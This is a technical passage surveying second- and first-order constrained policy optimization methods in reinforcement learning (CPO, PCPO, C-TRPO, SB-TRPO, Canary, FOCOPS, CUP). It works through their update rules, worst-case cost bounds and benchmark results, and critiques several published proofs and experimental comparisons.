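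Lagrangian methods also rely on estimates from old data, but a persistent error affects them differently. Suppose the surrogate always underestimates cost by 10. With a limit of 25, CPO picks a policy with a predicted cost of 25 and gets one with an actual cost of 35. At the next update it measures 35, aims for 25, and gets 35 again, because its calculation doesn't account for the error in the last prediction. TRPO-Lagrangian changes $\lambda$ according to measured cost, so $\lambda$ keeps rising for as long as cost stays at 35. Eventually the penalty is large enough to bring cost down, even though the predictions are no more accurate.

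This would explain both parts of the 2019 result, but the published curves don't show the gap between predicted and actual cost at each update, only return, cost and cost rate. It also doesn't account for why the surrogate was accurate enough in 2017.

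## Second-order successors to CPO: projection and safe trust regions

CPO's failures in Safety Gym pointed to two weaknesses in its update. First, a policy over the limit may return slowly, because a recovery step ignores reward and cannot leave the trust region. PCPO addresses this problem. Second, when a policy is under the limit, the constraint does not affect the update until the predicted cost reaches $d$, which C-TRPO addresses. Both methods keep CPO's surrogates and the curvature matrix $H$, so any error in the predicted cost affects them too.

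### A reward step followed by a projection

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, split each update into two stages. PCPO first takes an ordinary TRPO step, as if there were no limit. If the predicted cost is then too high, it moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost equals $d$. As before, let $g$ and $b$ be the gradients of reward and predicted cost, and $c$ the amount by which the current policy is over the limit. The reward step $y$ and the complete step $x$ are

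$$y=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top H^{-1}g}}\;H^{-1}g,\qquad x=y-\max\Big(0,\;\frac{b^\top y+c}{b^\top L^{-1}b}\Big)\,L^{-1}b.$$

The numerator $b^\top y+c$ is the predicted excess after the reward step. The matrix $L$ determines how PCPO measures distance when it picks the nearest policy. PCPO minimizes the KL divergence when $L=H$, and the Euclidean distance between the weights when $L$ is the identity matrix.

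The two-weight example from the account of CPO ($H$ the identity, $\delta=0.005$, $g=(3,4)$, $b=(5,0)$) shows how the methods differ. The two projections are the same in this example.

| Excess before the step | CPO step | PCPO step | Change in reward, CPO | Change in reward, PCPO | Predicted excess afterwards, CPO | Predicted excess afterwards, PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | (0.06, 0.08) | (0.06, 0.08) | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
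| 0 | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.08) | +0.40 | +0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.3 | (−0.06, 0.08) | (−0.06, 0.08) | +0.14 | +0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.6 | (−0.1, 0) | (−0.12, 0.08) | −0.30 | −0.04 | +0.1 | 0 |

In the last row, CPO's recovery step does not bring the policy back within the limit. PCPO does so in one update and loses almost no reward, but its step has a KL divergence of 0.0104, about twice the trust-region radius.

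The second row shows a disadvantage of PCPO. When the policy is at the cost limit, CPO takes a full-length step within the trust region in a direction that doesn't raise cost, while PCPO keeps only the part of the reward step that remains after projection. If the gradients of reward and cost were 10 degrees apart, PCPO's step would be 17% as long as CPO's. This difference should matter most in tasks that both reward and penalize speed.

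The choice of projection affects where PCPO stops learning. With the KL projection, it stops at the cost limit when $g$ points in the same direction as $b$, so no small change to the policy raises reward without raising cost. With the Euclidean projection, it stops when $H^{-1}g$ points in the same direction as $b$, and a small change may still raise reward without raising cost.

### Bounds for feasible and infeasible policies

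If the current policy is feasible, PCPO with the KL projection has the same worst-case bound on cost as CPO. Projecting onto a convex set cannot increase the distance to a policy already in the set, so the new policy stays within $\delta$ of the old one. (The proof also treats KL divergence as symmetric, which is nearly true for small steps.)

Yang and colleagues also bound the case that CPO's theorem leaves out, in which the current policy is over the limit by $c$:

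$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\big(\delta+c^2/(2s)\big)}\;\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad s=b^\top H^{-1}b.$$

The added term is the KL divergence needed to return to the limit. In the last row of the table, it raises the allowed excess by 56% for the same $\varepsilon_C$.

They give a matching bound for reward, but it cannot hold as stated. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, the bound rules out any fall in reward, yet the robot with two routes has to give up 0.2 of its return to bring its expected cost from 26 back to 25. The proof drops the predicted change in reward, which is never negative when the starting policy is feasible but can be negative when it is infeasible, as the −0.04 in the table shows.

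With the settings Yang and colleagues used ($\delta=10^{-4}$, $\gamma=0.995$ and $\varepsilon_C=0.1$), the allowed excess is about 56, while the highest limit in their experiments was 10. These values don't support their conclusion that a small $\delta$ keeps the worst case tolerable.

### PCPO's own tests

The tests reused Circle and Gather, each with the point robot and the ant, and added two traffic tasks. In Grid, the agent controls traffic lights and earns reward for the flow of cars, but no light should stay red for more than 7 seconds. In Bottleneck, it steers a fleet of self-driving cars through a merge and should not hold human drivers at low speed for more than 10 seconds. The baselines were CPO, unconstrained TRPO, a Lagrangian method and a fixed penalty, with five runs per task. The Lagrangian and fixed-penalty baselines appear only in the point-robot results, so the tests provide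 little evidence against Lagrangian methods.

Yang and colleagues report that PCPO had, on average, 3.5 times fewer constraint violations and about 15% more reward than the earlier methods. For the same reward, it had 66 times fewer violations than CPO on Point-Circle and 15 times fewer on Point-Gather. PCPO still outperformed CPO when they cut the batch to 1% of its original size, although reward and cost fluctuated more.

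The small trust-region radius probably helped PCPO. All the methods used $\delta=10^{-4}$, a hundredth of the radius in CPO's original experiments. The length of a recovery step grows with $\sqrt\delta$, so CPO's recovery steps were about a tenth as long as they would have been at 0.01. PCPO's projection has no such cap. None of the methods had the failure predictor that gave CPO a safety margin in 2017. The projection should return the policy to the limit quickly, but the small radius may account for much of PCPO's advantage.

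With the KL projection, PCPO violated the constraint on Grid more than TRPO did, even though TRPO ignores cost. Yang and colleagues traced this to the conjugate gradient method, which PCPO, like CPO, uses to approximate $H^{-1}b$. Ten iterations gave a poor direction because $H$ was badly conditioned, meaning that some weight changes affected the policy far more than others. Twenty iterations reduced both the approximation error and the violations.

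### A trust region that shrinks near the limit

PCPO still takes its reward step without regard to cost. Constrained TRPO (C-TRPO), which Milosevic and colleagues introduced alongside their measure of cost regret, changes the trust region. It measures distance so that policy changes that increase cost count as larger when the policy is close to the cost limit.

Let $m=d-J_C(\pi_k)$ be the current margin, and $u$ the predicted change in cost. C-TRPO replaces the average KL divergence with

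$$\bar D_C(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)=\bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)+\beta\big[\phi(m-u)-\phi(m)+\phi'(m)\,u\big],$$

and then maximizes the reward surrogate subject to $\bar D_C\le\delta$. The function $\phi$ is convex and becomes infinitely steep as the margin reaches zero. The bracket measures how far $\phi$ rises above its tangent line at the current margin, so it is zero when $u=0$ and positive otherwise. If the predicted cost exceeds $d$, the divergence is infinite by definition. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the barrier.

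The idealized method uses the new policy's true cost and compares the policies in the opposite order. Its divergence goes to infinity as the new policy approaches the cost limit, so every trust region contains only safe policies. The practical version has to use predicted cost. With $\phi(x)=x\log x$, which worked best in the experiments, its barrier term rises only to $\beta m$ at the cost limit and jumps to infinity beyond it.

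For this $\phi$, the usual quadratic approximation replaces the curvature matrix $H$ with

$$H_C=H+\frac{\beta}{m}\,b\,b^\top.$$

The extra term penalizes movement along the cost gradient and grows as the margin shrinks. In the two-weight example, a policy 0.4 under the limit takes these steps:

| $\beta$ | Step | Predicted change in reward | Predicted change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.060, 0.080) | +0.50 | +0.30 |
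| 0.01 | (0.040, 0.086) | +0.46 | +0.20 |
| 0.1 | (0.010, 0.096) | +0.42 | +0.05 |
| 1 | (0.001, 0.100) | +0.40 | +0.006 |

CPO would take the step in the first row. At $\beta=1$, the policy moves almost parallel to the cost limit and loses a fifth of the predicted reward gain. The barrier term has the units of cost, but KL divergence is dimensionless, so the same $\beta$ is stricter for cost summed over an episode than for cost averaged over its steps.

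Milosevic and colleagues prove that the C-TRPO update approaches CPO's as $\beta$ goes to 0. For any positive $\beta$, C-TRPO's trust region lies inside the set of policies that CPO allows, and as $\beta$ shrinks, the region grows to fill the interior of that set. The proof applies to the trust region before the quadratic approximation. With the approximation, $H_C$ tends to $H$ as $\beta$ goes to 0, so the step approaches TRPO's, and only the line search then keeps predicted cost under the limit.

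Estimation errors can still push a policy over the cost limit, and many policies start above it. C-TRPO then switches to CPO's recovery step and, with hysteresis, leaves reward out of the objective until cost falls below a lower threshold. The experiments set this threshold at 80% of the limit, or 20 for a limit of 25. Without this gap, a policy can get stuck at the limit, where the barrier allows very little movement.

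### C-TRPO's guarantees

C-TRPO's bound for a single update has the same form as CPO's. Converted to the notation used here, it is

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le\text{predicted cost}+\frac{\sqrt{2(\delta-\beta\bar D_\phi)}\;\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\bar D_\phi$ is the bracketed barrier term. Whatever part of $\delta$ the barrier uses up is no longer available for KL divergence, so the second term is never larger than CPO's for the same $\varepsilon_C$. The saving can be tiny, though. In the $\beta=1$ row, the barrier term takes less than 1% of $\delta$, precisely because the step avoids raising cost. The caution shows up in the predicted cost, and the allowance for prediction error stays about as large as before.

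Milosevic and colleagues prove a stronger theorem for the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights follow a continuous path. A path that starts at a safe policy never leaves the safe set, and its return converges to the best return of any safe policy. If several policies are optimal, the path converges to the one closest to the starting policy, as measured by the constrained divergence. Penalty methods that use a fixed barrier in the objective generally converge to a slightly suboptimal policy. C-TRPO avoids that bias because its barrier affects only the path to the optimum.

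The theorem makes demanding assumptions: states and actions are finite, every policy visits every state, and the gradients and costs are exact. The weights must also be able to represent every policy and change it in every direction, which is possible with a table of action probabilities but may not be with a practical neural network. In practice, training also takes finite steps and uses noisy data. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect the barrier to work, but experiments are needed to measure how much protection remains under these conditions.

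### Ten methods on eight tasks

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods in Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym. The baselines included CPO, PCPO, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, the first-order methods CUP and FOCOPS, and the penalty method P3O. Four tasks reward a simulated animal or humanoid for running but penalize high speed, and four involve navigation. They trained each method for 10 million steps with five seeds per task. The usual constraint limit in this benchmark is 25.

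Averaged over tasks, C-TRPO earned about as much reward as the leading methods and ended within the cost limit, while CPO and CUP ended over it. TRPO-Lagrangian also ended within the limit, but it had notably higher cost regret than the other safe methods. P3O had the lowest cost regret but earned less reward.

The results for individual tasks are less uniform:

| Task | Final cost, CPO | Final cost, C-TRPO | Cost regret, CPO | Cost regret, C-TRPO | Cost regret, TRPO-Lagrangian | Cost regret, P3O |
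|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 25.1 | 18.8 | 1,324 | 244 | 2,774 | 11 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 23.1 | 20.0 | 1,142 | 105 | 2,547 | 228 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 16.2 | 12.2 | 117 | 186 | 1,110 | 0 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 25.7 | 20.4 | 3,568 | 1,056 | 6,076 | 14 |
| Racecar Circle | 23.1 | 21.7 | 2,247 | 1,466 | 4,890 | 1,368 |
| Point Goal | 28.2 | 29.6 | 2,532 | 2,460 | 4,095 | 1,215 |
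| Point Push | 28.9 | 27.1 | 2,701 | 2,626 | 2,828 | 832 |
| Car Button | 33.5 | 36.8 | 6,067 | 6,300 | 10,343 | 12,134 |

C-TRPO's advantage over CPO comes mainly from three of the speed-limit tasks, where it cut cost regret by a factor of 3 to 11. On Point Goal, Point Push and Car Button, its regret was within 4% of CPO's, and both methods ended over the limit. If each update used 20,000 steps, as in OmniSafe's example configuration, C-TRPO's regret of 6,300 on Car Button would mean an average excess of 12.6 per update. The final excess there was 11.8, so C-TRPO would have exceeded the limit by about half throughout training.

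The overall average does not show this because it is an interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. With 40 runs per method, it drops the ten lowest scores, which can include all five Car Button runs. This limits the effect of outliers, but it can also remove the evidence that a method fails on an entire task.

TRPO-Lagrangian had more cost regret than C-TRPO on all eight tasks, the most consistent result in the table. This is what the theory suggests for a multiplier that reacts only after a violation. P3O lost reward only on the navigation tasks. On Racecar Circle its reward was 0.9, against 30.3 for C-TRPO, but on the speed-limit tasks the two were about equal (3,123 against 3,099 on Ant, for example).

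Milosevic and colleagues ran C-TRPO and CPO with and without hysteresis to test whether it alone explained C-TRPO's lead, since aiming for 20 after a violation adds a temporary safety margin. Hysteresis made both methods safer and slightly lowered C-TRPO's reward. C-TRPO without hysteresis still had less cost regret than CPO with it, so the new trust region also contributes to the lead.

On the Ant task, cost regret rose as more random noise was added to C-TRPO's estimates of future cost, and reward fell slightly at a standard deviation of 0.5. The barrier depends on predicted cost, so poor predictions put it in the wrong place. That may be why C-TRPO gained so little in most of the navigation tasks, where the cost signal comes from brief contact with hazards and is harder to predict. CPO was not tested with the same noise, so it is unclear which method tolerates noise better.

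### When other teams ran the same methods

Researchers who test their own method choose the tasks, the settings for competing methods and the summary statistic, and they usually know their own method's settings best. Their results can show that the method works on some tasks, and an ablation like the one above can show which component helps. These results are much weaker evidence of how methods rank, since a competing method may do badly only because it was poorly tuned.

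Studies disagree on whether PCPO earns more reward than CPO. PCPO's creators found that it did, but Milosevic and colleagues measured 1,710 for PCPO against 3,107 for CPO on Ant, and 1,228 against 2,824 on HalfCheetah. *CSPO*, which re-ran these methods in OmniSafe, reports nearly the same gap on Ant, 1,729 against 3,056. Both later teams were promoting methods of their own, but neither had an obvious reason to favour CPO over PCPO. The shortened steps at the limit would explain the pattern. On Ant, reward and cost both rise with speed, so the projection removes most of the reward step. On Point Goal, where reward and cost conflict less directly, Milosevic and colleagues measured a smaller gap, with 18.8 for PCPO and 20.4 for CPO.

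C-TRPO's results, including its failures, held up better in *CSPO*, which covers nine tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. C-TRPO finished under the limit on all five speed-limit tasks but over it on Car Button (34.8), Point Button (28.9) and Car Goal (28.3). CPO's cost was lower on all three of these navigation tasks, though it still exceeded the limit on two. C-TRPO earned less reward than CPO on Humanoid (5,451 against 6,213) and Point Goal (19.3 against 22.6).

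Results were very different in the *SB-TRPO* tests, which set the cost limit to zero. C-TRPO's reward was 4.2 on Hopper, against 880 for CPO, and negative on five of the other six tasks. Its barrier could rarely operate because any policy with a nonzero cost exceeds a limit of zero, and 80% of that limit is also zero. C-TRPO therefore does little except minimize cost unless a batch contains no unsafe steps. On Car Circle, most updates by both CPO and C-TRPO pointed at right angles to the reward gradient or away from it, which suggests that both methods spent much of training in recovery. These scores are weak evidence of how C-TRPO's trust region behaves under a positive limit.

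*SB-TRPO* introduces a second-order method for this strict case that has no recovery phase. Each update computes the largest cost reduction available inside the trust region, requires only a fixed fraction of it (75% in the main tests), and uses the rest of the step to improve reward. The paper gives a small example in which an agent can earn reward only by entering a state where one of two actions is unsafe. CPO's recovery step makes the agent less likely to enter that state, instead of teaching it to choose the safe action there. On Point Goal, SB-TRPO earned a reward of 2.4 and completed 68% of episodes without any cost, while CPO completed 86% but earned −1.5. SB-TRPO does not directly support arbitrary positive limits, so it can't replace CPO when the budget is 25.

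### Limiting the chance of a costly episode

All these methods limit average cost. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead limit the probability that an episode's cost exceeds $d$. Their method, Canary, relies on Cantelli's inequality, which bounds that probability for any distribution with a given mean and standard deviation. To keep the probability below $p$, it is enough that

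$$J_C(\pi)+\sigma(\pi)\sqrt{\tfrac1p-1}\;\le\;d,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the episode's cost. For $p=0.02$ the square root is 7, so a policy whose cost has a standard deviation of 3 needs a mean of at most 4 under a limit of 25. Canary puts this constraint into a CPO-style update. If no policy in the trust region satisfies it, the method first brings the mean under the limit and then works on the inequality.

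Tangri and Calliess tested Canary at $p=0.02$ with 30 seeds per task. The tasks were EcoAnt, in which an ant has a limited battery, PointGoal, a version of the Safety Gym task, and IcyLake, a small grid with icy squares. They gave the CPO baseline a cost of 1 for each episode over the limit and 0 for the rest. The other two baselines limit the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes, one with a Lagrange multiplier and PPO, the other with a trust region.

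| Method | EcoAnt, chance of exceeding limit | EcoAnt, reward | PointGoal, chance of exceeding limit | PointGoal, reward | IcyLake, chance of exceeding limit | IcyLake, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2% | 81 | 1.1% | 4.0 | 1.6% | 0.67 |
| CPO | 3.0% | 203 | 6.0% | 12.1 | 4.1% | 0.96 |
| Lagrangian, worst 2% | 4.8% | 48 | 4.5% | 7.3 | 35.4% | 1.0 |
| Trust region, worst 2% | 3.8% | 123 | 1.5% | 6.4 | 2.0% | 0.93 |

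Canary was the only method whose average violation rate stayed under 2% on every task, but it earned considerably less reward. The comparison disadvantages CPO, because only about two episodes in a batch of 100 would carry any cost signal when the policy is at the target. Canary learns from the cost of every episode, so its estimates stay usable when violations are rare.

Canary's safety comes from its wide margin. The Cantelli constraint requires policies to be 7 standard deviations below the limit. Every seed in EcoAnt and PointGoal ended up violating it, with typical policies 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations below the limit, respectively. Almost all of them still met the 2% target, because Cantelli's inequality has to cover far worse distributions than these. Tangri and Calliess also extend CPO's worst-case bound to their constraint, but they ran the experiments with undiscounted cost,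 and the bound is infinite at $\gamma=1$.

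## First-order methods that avoid the second-order step

Even with perfect data, CPO's update is approximate because it relies on linear and quadratic approximations, conjugate gradients and a line search. With several costs, the closed-form solution for $\lambda$ no longer applies, and each update needs an inner optimization to find the multipliers. PPO avoids all this by taking many small gradient steps on random parts of the batch.

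*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) introduces FOCOPS, a method designed to solve CPO's constrained problem with PPO's techniques. It is meant to remove CPO's approximation errors, leaving only the sampling error.

### Solving the update over all policies

FOCOPS first ignores the network and treats the action probabilities themselves as the unknowns. The problem is CPO's, with the cost constraint multiplied by $1-\gamma$:

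$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_R(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\le(1-\gamma)\big(d-J_C(\pi_k)\big),\quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

Expected reward and cost advantages are linear in the probabilities, and KL divergence is convex in them. The problem is therefore convex, which it would not be in the weights of a network. If the current policy is feasible, there is no duality gap, so prices can replace the constraints. With $\lambda$ as the price of cost and $\eta$ as the price of KL divergence, the problem splits into a separate one for each state:

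$$\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\;\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[A_R(s,a)-\lambda A_C(s,a)-\eta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_k(a\mid s)}\Big].$$

The probabilities must sum to 1, which adds another multiplier, $\zeta$. Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives

$$A_R-\lambda A_C-\eta\Big(\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_k}+1\Big)+\zeta=0.$$

The log of the probability ratio is therefore $(A_R-\lambda A_C)/\eta$ plus a constant that is the same for every action in the state. Taking exponentials gives the ideal update:

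$$\pi^\star(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_k(a\mid s)}{Z(s)}\exp\Big(\frac{A_R(s,a)-\lambda A_C(s,a)}{\eta}\Big),$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose a robot at the edge of a hazard crosses it or turns away with equal probability. Crossing has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 0.5, and turning away has advantages of -1 and -0.5. At $\eta=1.5$, the ideal policy crosses 79% of the time if $\lambda=0$, 69% if $\lambda=0.8$, 50% if $\lambda=2$ and 21% if $\lambda=4$. A larger $\eta$ would bring the other three figures closer to 50%.

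If the current policy is feasible and the Lagrange multipliers are exact, the ideal update has the same worst-case bound on constraint violation as CPO. Zhang, Vuong and Ross used $\delta=0.02$ and $\gamma=0.99$ on most tasks. With these values, the bound allows a violation of up to 1,980 times $\varepsilon_C$, so it is as uninformative as it was for CPO.

### Fitting the network

A network usually can't represent $\pi^\star$ exactly, so FOCOPS trains it to come close, by minimizing the average of $D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^\star)$ over the states in the batch. The gradient in one state is

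$$\nabla_\theta D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_k)[s]-\frac1\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_k}\Big[\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_k(a\mid s)}\big(A_R-\lambda A_C\big)\Big].$$

$Z(s)$ drops out because it does not depend on $\theta$. This makes the method practical, since computing $Z(s)$ for a robot with continuous controls would require integrating over all possible actions.

The guarantee applies only to $\pi^\star$. The fitted network can have a different cost, especially if it fits badly in rarely visited states that matter for safety. Solving for the right multipliers would also require $Z(s)$, so FOCOPS doesn't do it. It keeps $\eta$ fixed at a value chosen by experiment, so $\pi^\star$ may lie outside the trust region. In the hazard example with $\lambda=0.8$, the divergence between the 69:31 policy and the old one is 0.074, almost four times $\delta$. To limit the divergence, FOCOPS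 leaves out any state where it already exceeds $\delta$ and ends the update when the batch average exceeds $\delta$.

### A multiplier learned from measured cost

The cost price needs to change during training. In theory, its update should follow the slope of the dual function, which is

$$(1-\gamma)\big(d-J_C(\pi_k)\big)-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi^\star}\big[A_C(s,a)\big].$$

Zhang, Vuong and Ross set the last term to zero, arguing that $\pi^\star$ is close to $\pi_k$, whose average cost advantage is zero. The result is PPO-Lagrangian's update rule, with the factor $1-\gamma$ absorbed into the learning rate. FOCOPS also caps $\lambda$.

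The missing term is the predicted change in cost, so $\lambda$ responds only to costs that have already been measured. If a policy is exactly at the limit and the next update is predicted to raise its cost by 5, the full slope would raise $\lambda$ at once, but the simplified rule raises it only after the higher cost appears in the data. CPO does use the prediction to compute its multiplier.

FOCOPS should therefore share the strengths and weaknesses of Lagrangian methods. It can correct a persistent error in the surrogate unless $\lambda$ reaches its cap first, but it may react too late to a sudden rise in cost.

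### The two gradients side by side

For one sampled state and action, let $\rho$ be the ratio of new to old action probability. The direction in which each method changes the weights is

$$\text{FOCOPS:}\quad\frac1\eta\Big[\nabla_\theta\rho\,(A_R-\lambda A_C)-\eta\,\nabla_\theta D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_k)[s]\Big]\;\text{ if } D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_k)[s]\le\delta,\text{ otherwise }0,$$

$$\text{PPO-Lagrangian:}\quad\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,\nabla_\theta\rho\,(A_R-\lambda A_C)\;\text{ if the clip is inactive, otherwise }0.$$

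At the start of every update, the new policy equals the old one, so the ratio is 1, the KL gradient is zero and the clip is inactive. Both methods therefore move the weights along $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\,(A_R-\lambda A_C)$ and differ only in scale.

The methods diverge as the policy moves. The table shows how strongly each method pushes up the probability of crossing in the hazard example, with $\lambda=0.8$, $\eta=1.5$, $\delta=0.02$ and PPO's usual clip of 0.2. It leaves out the scale factors $1/\eta$ and $1/(1+\lambda)$.

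| Probability of crossing | FOCOPS | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 55% | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| 59% | 0.65 | 1.20 |
| 61% | 0 | 0 |

FOCOPS's updates weaken as the policy moves away from the old one, while PPO-Lagrangian's stay at full strength until the clip stops them. If the old policy chose equally between two actions, a KL limit of 0.02 and a 20% clip both stop the favored action at about 60%. The stopping points differ more for rare actions. If the old policy took an action 1% of the time, PPO's clip stops increasing its probability at 1.2%, but the KL limit lets it rise to about 3.6%. FOCOPS can therefore make a rare, dangerous action much more common in one update.

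Some versions of PPO-Lagrangian differ slightly from the one above. Zhang, Vuong and Ross give an objective for their baseline that clips only the reward term, so nothing in it limits how far the cost term can move the policy.

The KL penalty still links FOCOPS to CPO. For small steps, FOCOPS's loss is lowest at $x=\frac1\eta H^{-1}(g-\lambda b)$, which is CPO's step formula once $\lambda$ is on the same scale. Gradient descent on this loss could in principle reach the second-order step without computing $H$. In the hazard example, though, the stopping rule ends the descent at 60:40, well short of the ideal 69:31. Even at the same $\eta$, the step would match CPO's only if the two methods' values of $\lambda$ agreed.

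*CSPO* describes FOCOPS as a first-order primal-dual update. The implementation of FOCOPS is close to that of PPO-Lagrangian but limits the step differently.

### What the FOCOPS experiments found

Zhang, Vuong and Ross tested FOCOPS on six robots with a speed limit and on two Circle tasks, with ten seeds each. In the speed-limit tasks, cost is the robot's speed, and the limit is half the cost of an unconstrained PPO agent after a million steps. Total costs and limits are discounted sums, so a limit of 103 at $\gamma=0.99$ corresponds to an average speed of about 1.03. The table gives final reward, with cost in brackets.

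| Task | Limit | FOCOPS | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.1 | 1,830 (102.8) | 1,291 (98.8) | 1,586 (107.8) | 1,406 (100.3) |
| HalfCheetah | 152.0 | 1,612 (152.4) | 1,141 (151.5) | 1,622 (164.9) | 1,471 (150.1) |
| Hopper | 82.8 | 1,953 (81.8) | 1,434 (81.3) | 750 (87.6) | 1,167 (80.4) |
| Humanoid | 20.1 | 4,530 (18.6) | 471 (18.9) | 4,062 (19.2) | 3,953 (15.8) |
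| Swimmer | 24.5 | 31.9 (25.3) | 29.7 (24.7) | 21.2 (28.6) | 20.3 (23.9) |
| Walker2d | 81.9 | 2,486 (81.3) | 2,074 (81.7) | 1,153 (80.8) | 1,040 (78.1) |
| Ant-Circle | 50 | 966 (49.9) | 637 (50.4) | 417 (50.4) | 391 (50.0) |
| Humanoid-Circle | 50 | 1,106 (49.9) | 1,025 (50.3) | 698 (49.6) | 671 (47.9) |

FOCOPS earned the most reward on seven of the eight tasks. On HalfCheetah, TRPO-Lagrangian earned slightly more but exceeded the cost limit by 8.5%. CPO was the only method whose average cost stayed at or below the limit on every task, although FOCOPS exceeded it only slightly on HalfCheetah and Swimmer.

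The FOCOPS paper tuned the cap on $\lambda$ for FOCOPS and both Lagrangian baselines, trying 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and infinity and keeping the best value for each method. All three methods started $\lambda$ at zero and used a learning rate of 0.01 for it, with no reported search. The paper also tuned $\eta$ for FOCOPS, which the baselines lack. On the speed-limit tasks, every method updated after 2,048 steps, or about two full-length episodes, so the cost estimates came from very little data.

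PPO-Lagrangian's reward of 471 on Humanoid is surprisingly low for an algorithm so similar to FOCOPS, and the same paper contains evidence that it can do much better. In a separate test of the caps, also on the speed-limit tasks, Zhang, Vuong and Ross trained each method for a million steps. The table compares the two methods' rewards in the main results and in that test, using the caps from the main experiments (1 for PPO-Lagrangian and 2 for FOCOPS).

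| Task | PPO-Lagrangian's share of FOCOPS's reward, main results | Share in the test of caps |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 71% | 96% |
| HalfCheetah | 71% | 98% |
| Hopper | 73% | 97% |
| Humanoid | 10% | 84% |
| Swimmer | 93% | 80% |
| Walker2d | 83% | 89% |

The two methods had nearly the same cost in this second test. Zhang, Vuong and Ross don't explain the discrepancy, but the smaller gap is what one would expect from the gradients. FOCOPS still did better on all six tasks, so its gentler way of limiting the step may help, but the evidence for a large advantage is weak.

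FOCOPS's clearer benefit is that it is less sensitive than PPO-Lagrangian to the choice of cap on the multiplier. Removing the cap hardly changed FOCOPS's average reward but reduced PPO-Lagrangian's by about 17%. A cap that is too low can still make FOCOPS exceed the cost limit. On HalfCheetah, where the limit was 50% of unconstrained PPO's cost, FOCOPS reached 61% with a cap of 1 and 47% with a cap of 2. The hazard example shows why. If turning away becomes more attractive than crossing only when the multiplier exceeds 2, a robot trained with a cap of 2 never learns to cross less often.

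Zhang, Vuong and Ross also took the seed with the highest reward among those that ended within the cost limit and ran its policy on ten new seeds. FOCOPS had the highest reward on five of the six speed-limit tasks, but its average cost exceeded the limit on Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. Some deterioration is to be expected, because choosing a run for its low measured cost favours lucky runs.

### CUP and its projection

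Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, borrow PCPO's idea of a reward step followed by a projection, and carry out both with first-order gradients. In theory, their method, CUP, first finds an intermediate policy that maximizes the reward surrogate minus $\alpha\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}}$. It then finds the closest policy to it that satisfies

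$$\text{predicted cost}+\beta\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi)}\;\le\;d.$$

These penalties resemble the ones in CPO's fully guaranteed update.

CUP's theory also covers generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which most practical algorithms use. GAE estimates an advantage from the errors in the critic's predictions at the current and later steps:

$$\hat A_C=\sum_{\ell=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\omega)^\ell\big[c_{t+\ell}+\gamma V(s_{t+\ell+1})-V(s_{t+\ell})\big].$$

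At $\omega=0$, generalized advantage estimation (GAE) relies on the critic after a single step, and at $\omega=1$ it uses the actual costs for the rest of the episode. The CUP and FOCOPS experiments both used $\omega=0.95$ on the speed-limit tasks. CPO's bound assumes exact advantages, so a bound written in terms of GAE would be closer to what the code computes.

CUP's bound reduces to CPO's at $\omega=0$, but otherwise it depends on the number of states, $|S|$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\omega=0.95$, the factor that multiplies the worst-state error is about $495\,(1+0.94(|S|-1))$, compared with 9,900 for CPO. CUP's factor is lower only if there are 21 states or fewer. With 1,000 states it is 47 times CPO's, and for a robot with continuous positions and speeds it is infinite.

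The theorem about CUP's update also wrongly makes the allowed excess proportional to $\beta$, and therefore zero when there is no safety penalty. But with $\beta=0$ and $\omega=0$, the constraint is just CPO's, and the hall-and-room candidate would satisfy it even at nearly twice the limit. A larger penalty should tighten the bound. The proof inserts the factor $\beta$ into an inequality that did not originally contain it.

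The practical algorithm drops both penalties. It replaces the reward step with PPO's clipped update and the projection with gradient descent on

$$D_{KL}(\pi_{k+1/2}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)+\lambda\,\frac{1-\gamma\omega}{1-\gamma}\,\rho\,\hat A_C,$$

averaged over the batch, where $\pi_{k+1/2}$ is the intermediate policy. Yang, Ji and colleagues derive the update for $\lambda$ by the same argument as in FOCOPS. They assume that the predicted change in cost is about zero and arrive at PPO-Lagrangian's rule too.

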